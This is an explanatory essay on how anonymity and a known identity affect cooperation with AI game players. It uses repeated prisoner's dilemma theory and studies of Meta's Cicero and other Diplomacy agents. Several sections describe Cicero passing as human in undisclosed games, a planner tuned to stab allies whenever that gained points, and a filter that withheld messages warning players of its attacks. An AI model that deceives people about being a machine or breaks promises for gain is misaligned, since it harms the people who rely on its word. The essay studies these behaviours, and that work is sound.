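# How an AI player's anonymity, identity and known code change the way others cooperate and retaliate

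## Why repeated play supports cooperation, and what identity adds

In a repeated game, the same players meet over many rounds, so they can reward or punish each other for what they did in earlier ones. Economists use such games to explain cooperation that no court enforces. Rival firms avoid price wars, and neighbours repay informal loans, partly because the other side could retaliate if they didn't. This explanation assumes that the injured side can find the culprit again.

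When some players are AI systems, the others can be less certain whom they are playing with. A program may use an account that looks ordinary, or announce that it is a machine without saying which one. It may keep one name for years, or run in a thousand copies whose code anyone can read. Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, played with people who did not know that one of the players was a program. How these differences affect cooperation depends on how repetition supports it, and the standard model for that is the prisoner's dilemma.

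### The game and its payoffs

Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists A's points first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **A defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

The economists Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler used these numbers in experiments where people played each other. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) reused them in *Playing Against the Machine*, where people played the language model GPT-5.2.

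A earns more by defecting, whatever B does. Defecting earns A 37 points instead of 30 if B cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so two players who each maximize their own points end up with 17 apiece, when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

Meeting again changes this only if the players cannot foresee the last round. If both know that round ten is the end, neither has anything to fear after it and both defect in it. Round nine then carries no threat either, and the reasoning runs all the way back to round one. Experimenters therefore let chance end the game: after each round it goes on with a fixed continuation probability, written δ. At δ = 0.8 a game lasts five rounds on average, and in whatever round the players find themselves they can expect four more. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, ran games with both kinds of ending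 in the laboratory and found significantly more cooperation when chance decided. (In theoretical work δ often stands for patience instead, meaning the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The algebra is the same.)

### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

A strategy for a repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 with two computer tournaments, the first among programs from 14 game theorists and the second with 62 entries. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects for the rest of the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) show in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection together describe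 most of the strategies people use in 15 of the 17 experimental treatments for which they give estimates.

Grim trigger gives the cleanest calculation. Suppose A faces a partner who plays it. By cooperating throughout, A earns 30 a round, an expected total of 30/(1 − δ). By defecting now, A earns 37 once and 17 in every later round, since defection is also A's best answer to a partner who will never cooperate again. Cooperation is at least as good when

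30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 7/20 = 0.35.

At δ = 0.8, cooperating yields a total of 150 points and cheating yields 105, so the condition holds by a wide margin. A player who cheats gains 7 points at once but then loses 13 in each of the four further rounds expected, or 52 in all.

The threat is also credible, because B loses nothing by carrying it out. After a defection, B expects A to defect from then on, and against a defector B gets 17 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by departing from its plan at any point, including points the game never reaches if both keep to their plans.

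Tit-for-tat is milder, but its threat is less credible. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation earns 37 points and then 0, where steady cooperation would have earned 30 twice. Allowing for the chance that the game ends between the two rounds, defecting earns 37 points and cooperating earns 54. But suppose both players follow tit-for-tat and A has defected anyway. If B retaliates, the two take turns defecting, which is worth about 103 points to B from then on. If B forgives A, they return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 150. B would do better to forgive, and if A worked this out, A might doubt that B would retaliate. The threat deters A only if A believes it.

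### What the theory leaves open

Repetition can sustain many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. Under the version of the folk theorem in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), players who are patient enough and see all of one another's moves can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than it could secure against the worst the others can do. Here that minimum is 17. A and B might therefore settle on 30 each, or A might defect every third round while B keeps cooperating. A would then average a little over 32 and B would average 20, which B accepts because the alternative is 17. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium at any continuation probability, since a player who expects nothing but defection can do no better than defect.

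Exceeding the 0.35 threshold thus makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, and laboratory experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. By a person's seventh repeated game, first-round cooperation was 49 per cent in treatments where an equilibrium could support it and 14 per cent where none could. Even in the treatments that could support cooperation, about half the players defected in the first round.

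Doubt about the partner explains much of this. Suppose A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. At δ = 0.8, playing grim trigger earns A 150 points against a grim-trigger partner and 68 against a constant defector. Constant defection earns A 105 against a grim-trigger partner and 85 against a constant defector. Grim trigger is the better choice when 45p is at least 17(1 − p), that is, when p is at least about 0.27. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only in treatments where this threshold was low. This matters for an AI player because anything that moves A's estimate of p across the threshold can change A's choice, even if the payoffs stay the same.

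### Imperfect recognition

The 0.35 threshold assumes that a defector can never shake off its past. Suppose instead that, from one round to the next, others can still link a player to what it did with probability q. Once they lose the link they never recover it, and they treat the player as a newcomer. A punishment now reaches the next round only if the game continues and the link survives, which happens with probability δ × q. That product takes the place of δ in the condition:

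δ × q ≥ 0.35.

With δ = 0.8, q must be at least 0.4375. At perfect recognition, the cheat's expected loss is 52 points, as before. At q = 0.5 it is under 9, barely more than the 7 points gained by cheating, and at q = 0.25 it is a little over 3, so the cheat comes out ahead.

The threshold is the same even if a lost link can be restored. Suppose others recognise the defector in a share q of later rounds and take it for a newcomer in the rest. Its best strategy is then to defect in every round, earning 17 from partners who recognise it and 37 from those who do not. This strategy earns less than steady cooperation when q is above 0.44.

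At q = 0 there is no deterrent. Wolitzky describes a large population in which players can leave a partner and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about their past. If everyone cooperated on first meeting, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, earning the temptation payoff in every round. Unconditional trust between strangers is therefore not an equilibrium in this population, however long the players live.

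Reciprocity does not require names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism*, it may evolve among creatures that cannot recognise individuals, so long as each deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime, a point that goes back to Axelrod and Hamilton's *The Evolution of Cooperation*. A player with only one partner knows that any defection against it came from that partner. In a two-player game, the other player can therefore retaliate against an unnamed AI until the game ends, and anonymity protects the AI only afterwards.

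### Victims and third parties

With more than two players, a defector can be punished in two ways. The victim can retaliate when they next meet, which requires only the victim's own memory. People the defector never harmed can also refuse to cooperate with it, but they need access to its record. On eBay, a buyer and seller often deal only once, so the victim seldom gets a second meeting. Wolitzky notes that a bad rating works because it may discourage other people from trading with the seller.

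The economists Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari observed both responses in groups of four whose members changed partners at random and could see who had done what. Dal Bó and Fréchette's tabulation of the second-round choices shows that third parties punished defectors, though less than victims did. People cooperated 40 per cent of the time when they again met a partner who had just defected on them. They cooperated 62 per cent of the time with someone who had just defected on another member of the group, compared with 89 per cent with someone who had cooperated with another member. In a further treatment, people saw every action in the group but not who had taken it, and by the last game they cooperated significantly less than people who knew who had taken each action.

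A contagion strategy, analysed by the economist Michihiro Kandori, could in theory sustain cooperation among anonymous players. Every player cooperates until it sees one defection and then defects against everybody, so defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the player who started it. When John Duffy and Jack Ochs gave groups of 6 and 14 anonymous people the conditions for this, cooperation fell to about the level of one-off encounters. Anonymous cooperation is also fragile in theory. Wolitzky shows that if each player has even a small independent chance of being someone who always defects, average payoffs in a large anonymous population fall nearly to the mutual-defection level, however patient the players are. This is because the others already expect some defectors, so one more hardly changes what they see.

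Knowing names is also not enough to sustain cooperation in a large group. Players who know whom they are facing can run a separate grim trigger with each partner, but this deters defection only if the same pairs meet often. When pairs meet rarely and each player knows only about its own encounters, Wolitzky reports the same collapse in cooperation. Free communication between partners about how other players have behaved can restore it. People who have never dealt with an AI agent therefore gain little from knowing its name, unless somebody keeps and shares a record of its behavior under that name.

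### Four things others may know

Others may know nothing about an AI player, or they may know that it is an AI, which player it is, or how it decides. In practice, they can know one of these things without knowing the others, and each affects a different part of their calculation about whether to cooperate.

With an AI label, people know what kind of player they face but not how it has behaved. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment knew they were facing a chatbot, but the experimenters reset it before every new game, so it kept no history from earlier ones. Such a label can change p, the estimate of how a partner will behave, but not q.

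A player can have a lasting identity without being labelled as a human or an AI. Buyers can hold an online seller's past against it if its account has ten years of ratings, even without knowing whether a person or a program answers their messages. But a long record does not establish how the player decides. Someone who always cooperates and someone who plays grim trigger leave identical records as long as nobody defects on them, a problem Dal Bó and Fréchette face when inferring strategies from choices. The two differ only in how they would respond to a defection, which is what someone considering cheating wants to know.

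Others can know how a player decides without knowing who it is. Suppose someone publishes a tit-for-tat program and a thousand unnamed copies go online. Anyone who meets a copy can predict its response to every move without knowing which copy it is or who owns it. They have certainty instead of the estimate p, and whether that helps the program depends on its rule. A partner who understands tit-for-tat has reason to cooperate with it, but the best response to a program that always cooperates is to take 37 points from it every round.

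People have expectations even of a player they know nothing about, because they carry over what they have learned from earlier partners. In the pooled experiments, someone whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game cooperatively, even though the new partner was usually a different person. If an AI joins such a population unidentified, people treat it with the trust or caution that other players have earned.

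## Anonymity: how an unidentified bot gains from the retaliation others expect

Cicero played Diplomacy in an online league for eight weeks, starting in August 2022, against people who knew from earlier games how players tend to react to a betrayal. Nobody told them which games included a program. Cicero scored more than twice the human average, and some commentators attributed part of that success to its anonymity. Their argument depends on how the game makes players need one another and lets them cheat.

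### Promises and stabs

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. Players who hold more centres can keep more armies and fleets, and a player who reaches 18 centres wins outright. Units of equal strength block each other. If France sends one army against a German army in Munich, the German army stays where it is. If a neighbouring Italian army supports the French attack instead of moving, the attack wins two against one and the German army has to leave. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, note that players often cannot make progress alone, so they have to look for allies.

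Before the spring and autumn moves of each game year, the seven players in Diplomacy negotiate privately in pairs. They can promise anything, and the rules let them break their promises. They then all submit their orders at the same time. A player who has promised to support an ally may attack that ally instead, which Diplomacy players call a stab, and the victim finds out only when the orders take effect. The other five players see the attack on the board but did not hear the promise, so whether they regard the attacker as a traitor depends partly on what the victim tells them.

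A player who is betrayed in Diplomacy can retaliate from the next move onwards, but sending every unit against the traitor leaves the player's other borders open and may lose them centres they could have kept. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player loses nothing by punishing a partner who is going to defect anyway. Some people still retaliate in Diplomacy, so anyone planning a betrayal has to guess whether the victim will.

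The league's scoring and its fixed end also affected when a stab benefited the player making it. Games stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years, and if nobody had won by then, the players split the points in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Suppose the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centres. The leader's share is 100/230, or 43 per cent. If the leader takes one centre from the second player in the last autumn, its share rises to 51 per cent and the victim's falls from 28 to 21 per cent. The victim has no moves left with which to respond. Because everyone knew the end date, the threat of retaliation weakened as 1908 approached, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

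### Cicero's forty games

Cicero had a language model that learned to write messages from 40,408 online games with dialogue, and a planner that predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero played 40 league games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero played with six people in each game and 82 in all.

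Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Of the 19 participants who played at least five games, only one did better, a person who averaged 35 per cent over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

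Players in the league could not see one another's usernames during a game, so someone betrayed in one game had no reliable way to recognise the player responsible in the next. Within a single game, though, the same player controlled Austria from 1901 to 1908, so anyone Austria betrayed knew whom to attack.

The players do not seem to have detected Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message during the games suggesting that a player believed another was an AI. In a chat after a game, one person said they suspected that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead others in the league to identify it. Players may have had suspicions they did not type, and anyone hoping to exploit a bot had a reason to keep quiet. Cicero occasionally contradicted itself or sent messages that did not match its plans. The researchers suspect that time pressure helped it pass as human, as did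 the fact that people sometimes make the same kinds of mistakes. After the trial, the team told all the players that they had faced an AI.

### The free-rider argument

Diplomacy players differ widely in how they respond to a stab, or betrayal. Some accept it and bargain from their weaker position, while others spend the rest of the game making sure that the traitor loses. A player who cannot tell which kind of opponent they face has to be careful about stabbing anyone. Commentators argued that Cicero benefited from this caution without helping to produce it. When another player stabbed it, Cicero used its units to improve its own position instead of taking revenge. The commentators called such hidden bots free riders because they were protected by the fear of revenge, while vengeful humans made the sacrifices that kept stabbing dangerous.

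An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a stab gains the attacker 2 points, retaliation then costs the attacker 5, and 60 per cent of human players retaliate. Stabbing an unknown human yields on average

2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1,

so a sensible attacker holds back. This protects the 40 per cent who would have forgiven the stab as well as the 60 per cent who would not, since the attacker cannot tell them apart. Now suppose that a share b of the possible targets are bots that never retaliate. The average becomes

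2 − 0.6 × (1 − b) × 5 = 3b − 1,

which is positive once b exceeds one third. From the point of view of a person in Cicero's games, one of the six other players was a bot. At b = 1/6 the attacker still loses half a point on average, so even a person who knew the share would have held back. The league's players did not know it, and someone who assumes that all the opponents are human expects to lose the full point.

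A victim who retaliates also loses something by doing so, say 3 points. Some stabs gain the attacker so much that no threat prevents them. After such a stab, a human who retaliates loses a further 3 points, while the bot avoids that loss by not retaliating. Both had the same protection beforehand, so the bot ends up with more points.

Bots also weaken that protection for everyone once people know about them. With no bots in the pool, the threat deters any stab worth less than 3 points, which is 60 per cent of 5. If attackers know that one target in six is a bot that never retaliates, but cannot tell which, the threat deters only stabs worth less than 2.5. Even humans who are certain to retaliate may then be attacked for gains of between 2.5 and 3 points. Agents that do punish strengthen the protection. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that sanctions against agents that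 broke their promises helped to keep negotiating agents honest.

Noam Brown, one of the researchers who built Cicero, accepted much of this description but not the criticism. He was responding to comments on a demonstration in which one person played six known copies of Cicero. The team had instead designed it for games in which all the players are anonymous and come from a large pool, where people can reasonably assume that any opponent might retaliate. The agent therefore benefits from a tit-for-tat reputation without having to demonstrate it, and Brown thought relying on this was sensible in that setting.

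His defence is strongest across games. Revenge that loses points in an anonymous game cannot build a reputation for the next one, so a player who cares only about points has no reason to take it. The defence is weaker within a game, because the other players can see what happens on the board. If Austria doesn't retaliate for a stab in 1903, they may decide that Austria is safe to attack in 1904. A player who never retaliates is protected only as long as the others keep expecting retaliation despite what they have seen. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game.

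### What else could explain the score

Nobody has measured how much anonymity helped Cicero. All 40 league games were anonymous, so there are no games with an identified Cicero for comparison, and the bot had other advantages that could have produced a high score.

Cicero could negotiate with all six opponents at once. Brown and colleagues ran it on a separate machine for each conversation, with another machine to update its orders, while a person had to divide five minutes among the six. Meta says Cicero sent about 130 messages a game. In the team's data from webDiplomacy, the top 5 per cent of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, which suggests that frequent contact is associated with better results.

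Cicero also chose good moves. In simulated games against six agents that imitated human play, it scored an average of 32.0 per cent. The average fell to 25.8 per cent when the team replaced its position estimates, which it had learned by playing against itself, with estimates learned only from human games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues conclude in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero is better at strategy than human players, but they question how well it communicates.

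Cicero earned twice the human players' score in the league games, but it does not seem to have done so by cooperating more. A player can support another player's unit as it moves, and the support is useful only if that unit makes the move. Cicero took part in 2.6 such coordinated moves per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players. Good tactics could explain its higher score, and so could a habit of leaving alliances when they stopped being useful. The second explanation is closer to the free-rider argument, because such a habit is safest for a player whom others cannot recognise later.

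### How the planner uses anonymity

The free-rider argument could have been a guess about Cicero's behavior, but the team had in fact built anonymity into the planner. To predict what a player will do, the planner combines what people usually do in such a position with what would earn the player most. The probability π of an action a, meaning a full set of orders for one turn, follows the rule

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

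Here τ(a) is the probability of the action according to a model that imitates human players, given the board and the conversation so far. Q(a) is the share of the final score that the player can expect after taking the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the planner rescales the results to add up to 1. The higher λ (lambda) is, the more the player follows human habit rather than choosing actions for their expected score. Raising an action's value by λ multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7.

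The rule maximizes a player's expected value minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The penalty is there because a program that only maximizes value may stop playing in a way human allies understand.

In an invented example, France has promised not to attack Germany. Human players in France's position keep such a promise 80 per cent of the time and stab Germany the other 20 per cent. A stab would raise France's expected share of the score by five percentage points.

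| λ | Weight on keeping faith | Weight on the stab | Probability of a stab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1.18 = 0.24 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.33 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 148 = 29.7 | 97% |

With the same formula and the same human habits, France is mostly loyal at λ = 0.1 but almost certain to betray at λ = 0.01.

Cicero's planner modeled all players as sharing the same uncertainty about one another's λ. Brown and colleagues describe each value of λ as a type of player. The planner used six equally likely values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. (It multiplied these by ten on the first turn, to get a human variety of openings, and rescaled them when a position was unusually uncertain.) For each opponent, it ran 256 rounds of calculation. In each round it drew one λ for Cicero and another for the opponent, and adjusted each side's predicted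 play to the other's. It drew Cicero's λ from the same six values because the opponent would not know Cicero's real type.

When it came to choosing its own orders, Cicero stopped drawing from the spread. It took the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log τ(a),

with λ fixed at 0.003. In the invented case, the human preference for keeping faith is then worth only 0.003 × log(0.8/0.2), or about 0.004. Cicero would stab for any gain above roughly four tenths of a percentage point of the score, so it would certainly stab for five. A France drawn at random from the six types would do so about 68 per cent of the time. The planner thus predicted opponents who expected a more faithful player than the one they actually faced.

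The formula applies to revenge in the same way. Suppose Germany has been stabbed, people in its position retaliate 80 per cent of the time, and retaliation would lower Germany's expected share by 0.05. A Germany with λ = 0.1 retaliates 71 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 0.01 does so less than 3 per cent of the time. When retaliation improves its position, a low-λ player strikes back more reliably than people do. It almost never takes revenge at a loss, whereas vengeful humans do, which makes them dangerous to stab.

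Cicero did not need to plan a lie to do any of this. Its messages reflected the orders it intended at the time of writing, but the planner revised those orders whenever Cicero sent or received a message. A promise could therefore be accurate when Cicero made it and out of date soon after. A filter also blocked messages that would have lowered the expected value of Cicero's intended orders, for example by warning a player of an attack. Opponents could learn little about Cicero's λ from its messages, because the language model had learned to write as people do.

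Brown confirmed that anonymity is why the assumed spread differs from the single low value. If the players knew from the start which of them was the bot, he wrote, the planner should assume that they also know its λ. The agent would then play a more mixed strategy, making it harder to predict and exploit. But this would not restore the threat of costly revenge, because the bot would still retaliate only when doing so improved its expected score. In the pooling example, stabbing a known non-retaliator gains the full 2 points, however unpredictable its other moves are.

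### Why Meta did not identify the bot

The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players, but the league's players did not learn that any particular game included one. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether the agent could pass as human, and they expected disclosure to spoil the comparison between its play and people's. Success in Diplomacy depends on finding partners, and people who knew that a bot was present would try to find it and then be biased for or against working with it.

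After earlier experiments with people in a version of Diplomacy without dialogue, several participants told the researchers that they had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. They often could not tell it from the other players.

Players might gang up on a known bot because they dislike machines, but they could also do so for purely strategic reasons. At the start of a game, each player has several neighbours and no strong reason to attack one of them first. An attack works best when several players choose the same victim, and a known bot is an obvious choice even if nobody dislikes it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) mention this risk in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* when they explain why they kept players anonymous in their own tournament. They describe targeting the agent as "a simple way to break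 the symmetry".

Anonymity therefore protects a bot by hiding that it is unlikely to retaliate and by keeping the other players from agreeing on it as a common target. The second protection would help even a bot that retaliated as fiercely as any human.

### A tournament in which players knew a bot was present

The tournament tested agents in no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves. Sixty-two people took part in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The organisers told them that every game included an AI but not which player it was. To discourage collusion, they paid people by the hour instead of by results.

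These games had no fixed end. Each game had a 20 per cent chance of stopping at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and the chance rose to 40 per cent in 1913. The players knew these odds, so a player planning a late stab had to allow for another year in which the victim might retaliate. The contractor who ran the games ended too many of the first 80 or so early, until the researchers noticed and corrected this.

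Four agents played 50 games each. The two versions of the main agent, Diplodocus, used a range of λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 after the first turn and played at the lowest. Like Cicero, they assumed that other players did not know their type. BRBot had learned to play the best response to imitated human play, and DORA had learned only by playing against itself. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength.

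| Participant | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. But the result does show that an agent can do about as well as expert players when everyone knows that a bot is present and nobody knows when the game will end. In Cicero's games, the other players did not know that a bot was present and the final year was fixed, but neither condition seems to be necessary for a strong score.

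The pooling example suggests why the announcement may have done little harm. A player who knows that one of six opponents is a bot still faces five who may retaliate, and stabbing one of the six at random loses half a point on average. The bot loses this protection only when people can tell which player it is. The tournament did not test this explanation directly, since it had no games with an identified agent or without the announcement.

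DORA's poor result shows that anonymity does not protect a bot that misjudges people. Such a bot can avoid the losses that come with taking revenge, but it still has to anticipate revenge by others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) had already found that a single DORA does badly among six agents built from human data, even though six DORAs easily beat one such agent. It had learned conventions that worked only with other DORAs. After the tournament, three expert players reviewed the play of all four agents without knowing which agent they were judging in any game. One of them observed that DORA did not seem to understand vindictiveness. As Turkey, it repeatedly appeared to expect Russia not to attack.

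Some of the experts' comments on Diplodocus support the claim that such agents do not hold grudges. One wrote that Diplodocus-High often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. Another found that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning a partnership before it had brought any benefit. One would expect this of a low-λ player, which chooses each turn whatever will earn the most from the current position. But the evidence is thin and mixed. Each expert saw only seven games per agent. One of them praised Diplodocus-High for sparing weak allies it could easily have stabbed, and rated Diplodocus-Low as very weak, while the other two considered Diplodocus-Low the strongest of the four agents.

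Anonymity also made it harder for the human players to learn the bot's style. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Diplomacy players normally learn one another's styles and use them to decide whom to trust. The expert who most wanted Diplodocus-Low as an ally said that what made it change sides was quite predictable, and that a player could potentially exploit this. The people in the tournament had little chance to do so, because they did not know which of their six opponents it was.

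## Known behaviour: what others do when they expect no retaliation

The expert who found Diplodocus-Low's changes of side predictable was reviewing finished games. To exploit this predictability during play, an opponent would have had to know which player was the bot. Once opponents can recognise a bot and have learned that it doesn't retaliate, they can betray it without fearing revenge. Commentators on Cicero predicted that people would then betray such bots more often, and that the bots would do much worse. People who knew they were playing against bots lied to them more, but did not usually win.

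### The exploitation argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a player betrays someone depends partly on the response the player expects.
2. A planner that only tries to improve its position from now on will rarely pay to punish anyone.
3. Opponents who can recognise this planner learn how it responds.
4. They therefore betray it more often, and gain by doing so.

If players care about points, the first premise follows from arithmetic. A stab is worth G − rC to the attacker, where G is the immediate gain, r is the probability of retaliation and C is the number of points the attacker loses if the victim retaliates. In the earlier example, with G = 2 and C = 5, a stab is worth −1 against someone who retaliates 60 per cent of the time and 2 against someone who never does.

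The second premise needs the word "rarely" because a planner like Cicero's does strike back when a counterattack improves its position. But its response is easier to predict than a person's. Suppose a counterattack would benefit the planner after half of all possible stabs, so that it retaliates nearly as often as the humans do. A stab that draws retaliation is worth −3 points to the attacker, and any other stab is worth 2. An attacker who stabs without checking loses half a point on average, but one who first works out whether the planner would gain from striking back can choose only the safe stabs and gain 2 points each time.

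Some agents also can't remember an attack long enough to retaliate for it later. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, an earlier agent from the company that built Cicero. Its neural network received only the current board, the board at the previous movement turn and the orders given since then, so a betrayal two game years earlier could influence it only through the units' current positions. The researchers suggest that this short memory may also have kept SearchBot from foreseeing how others would react when it attacked them. Near the end of some games, it kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop someone else from winning.

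### One person against six known Ciceros

Commentators based much of the argument on a recorded demonstration game in which an experienced player took Russia, knowing that copies of Cicero controlled the other six powers. Early on, he moved into Galicia, which he and Austria had agreed to leave empty, and the war that followed nearly eliminated him. From about the spring of 1904, he asked himself what a bot would do in each position, and his results improved.

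He could now attack a neighbour without worrying that it would retaliate years later. The bots sometimes threatened to punish an attacker by giving their centres to another player, as some furious human players do, but they mostly didn't carry out these threats. He went on to win, although the commentators thought he made a mistake when he held back from a move because it might annoy Austria, since annoying a bot had no later consequences.

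A single game is weak evidence, and this player also had some luck. Italy betrayed Austria just when Russia most needed relief, and one of his crucial guesses about an opponent's move was right. It is also unclear whether Austria attacked because of the broken agreement or because the position favoured it. All six opponents ran the same program, so anything he learned about one applied to the rest, whereas a player in Cicero's league met one bot and five other people.

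Brown objected that the team had not designed Cicero for this setting, and that an identified Cicero would mix its moves more. SearchBot's results suggest how much choosing at random among several good moves can help. Gray and colleagues calculated how much the players could gain in total on the opening turn if each switched to its best reply. They could gain 0.0088 of the total score if they knew exactly which policy SearchBot had settled on, but only 0.00038 if they knew the program without the random numbers it would draw. However, mixing conceals only the bot's next moves, and an attacker can still count on it not to retaliate at a loss to itself.

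### Players who knew they faced bots

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games of Diplomacy with messages, and told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. People took 69 places in total and Cicero took 99. Each turn allowed ten minutes of negotiation, and the games typically ended after 14 movement turns, or seven game years.

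During the games, people guessed which of their opponents were bots. The researchers scored these guesses with an F-score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the players marked as bots who really are bots, and recall is the share of the bots that the person has marked. The F-score is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so it is 1 only if someone marks every bot and no humans. The average was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 by the end. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

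These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the opponents were bots. In a game with three people and four Ciceros, each person faces four bots and two humans. Someone who marks all six as bots gets a precision of two thirds and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.8. The rise from 0.58 shows that people changed their guesses in the right direction, but a final score of 0.81 doesn't establish that they could tell bots from humans. In a survey with 42 responses, 29 per cent agreed that they could identify all the AIs, and 33 per cent disagreed.

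Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, even though the people playing knew that bots were present. It had 59 per cent of the places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had been equally likely to win. Comparing players of the same power gives a better idea of its advantage. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, and people with 1.0. As Turkey, the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. As Italy, they were almost the same, at 4.1 and 3.9.

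People lied to the bots more often than to each other. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and recorded 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. They also sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, but the rate of lying was still higher, at about 5.3 per cent of messages to Cicero and 2.0 per cent of messages to humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that Cicero "does not hold grudges". This is what the exploitation argument predicts, but none of the seven statements that players rated in the survey mentioned grudges. People may also lie more readily to a machine because they feel less guilty about it, or because they think it is lying to them. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, and 7.1 per cent of other people's.

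People lied to Cicero more often than to one another, but a program that compared the moves players promised with the orders they submitted found no sign that they broke more promises to it. The researchers' program detected broken commitments in 1.2 per cent of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another. It would miss many betrayals because it checked only promises about particular moves. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it in a way the program could not detect.

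Lying to Cicero may also have brought people little benefit. When a person suggested a move that the recipient had not planned, human recipients adopted it 21.1 per cent of the time and Cicero 8.6 per cent. A player who tries to lure an ally's army away from the border gains nothing if the ally ignores the suggestion.

### Two champions against six copies of a bot

In 2020, Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to try to exploit bots. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same bot without exchanging messages. They played 35 games against each of three bots, five as each power.

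| Bot | How it chose its moves | Champions' average score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Imitated human players | 39.1% |
| Blueprint | Imitated above-average human players with an improved network | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | Used Blueprint's predictions to search for a better move | 5.7% |

An even share among the seven powers is 14.3 per cent, so the champions did well against the two imitators and badly against SearchBot. They scored against SearchBot only as France, averaging 40 per cent in those games. With each power, they played DipNet first and SearchBot last, so any general skill they gained at exploiting bots should have helped them most against SearchBot.

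A program with more practice did better than the champions, though against an easier target. Training an opponent against SearchBot would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a faster network to imitate it and then trained another program to beat the imitation. This program scored at least 42 per cent against six copies of the imitation. A separate program trained to beat Blueprint scored at least 54 per cent against six copies of Blueprint. The real SearchBot was stronger than the imitation and almost certainly harder to exploit, but the result suggests that a bot can have weaknesses that two experts do not find in 35 games.

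Neither these games nor those of Wongkamjan and colleagues can show how many points a bot loses by not retaliating. The champions' scores fell as the bots became more skilful, but none of the bots had a rule for punishing betrayal. The two imitators may have copied some revenge from the human games they learned from, but the champions still scored above an even share against them. In the Cicero games, the same program played every time, and its skill could have hidden a large loss from extra betrayals. Separating the effect of skill from that of not retaliating would require two versions of one agent, equally skilful and easy to recognise, only one of which punished betrayal even when this lost it points. Researchers could then compare how often people betrayed each version and what they gained.

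### Making a threat credible

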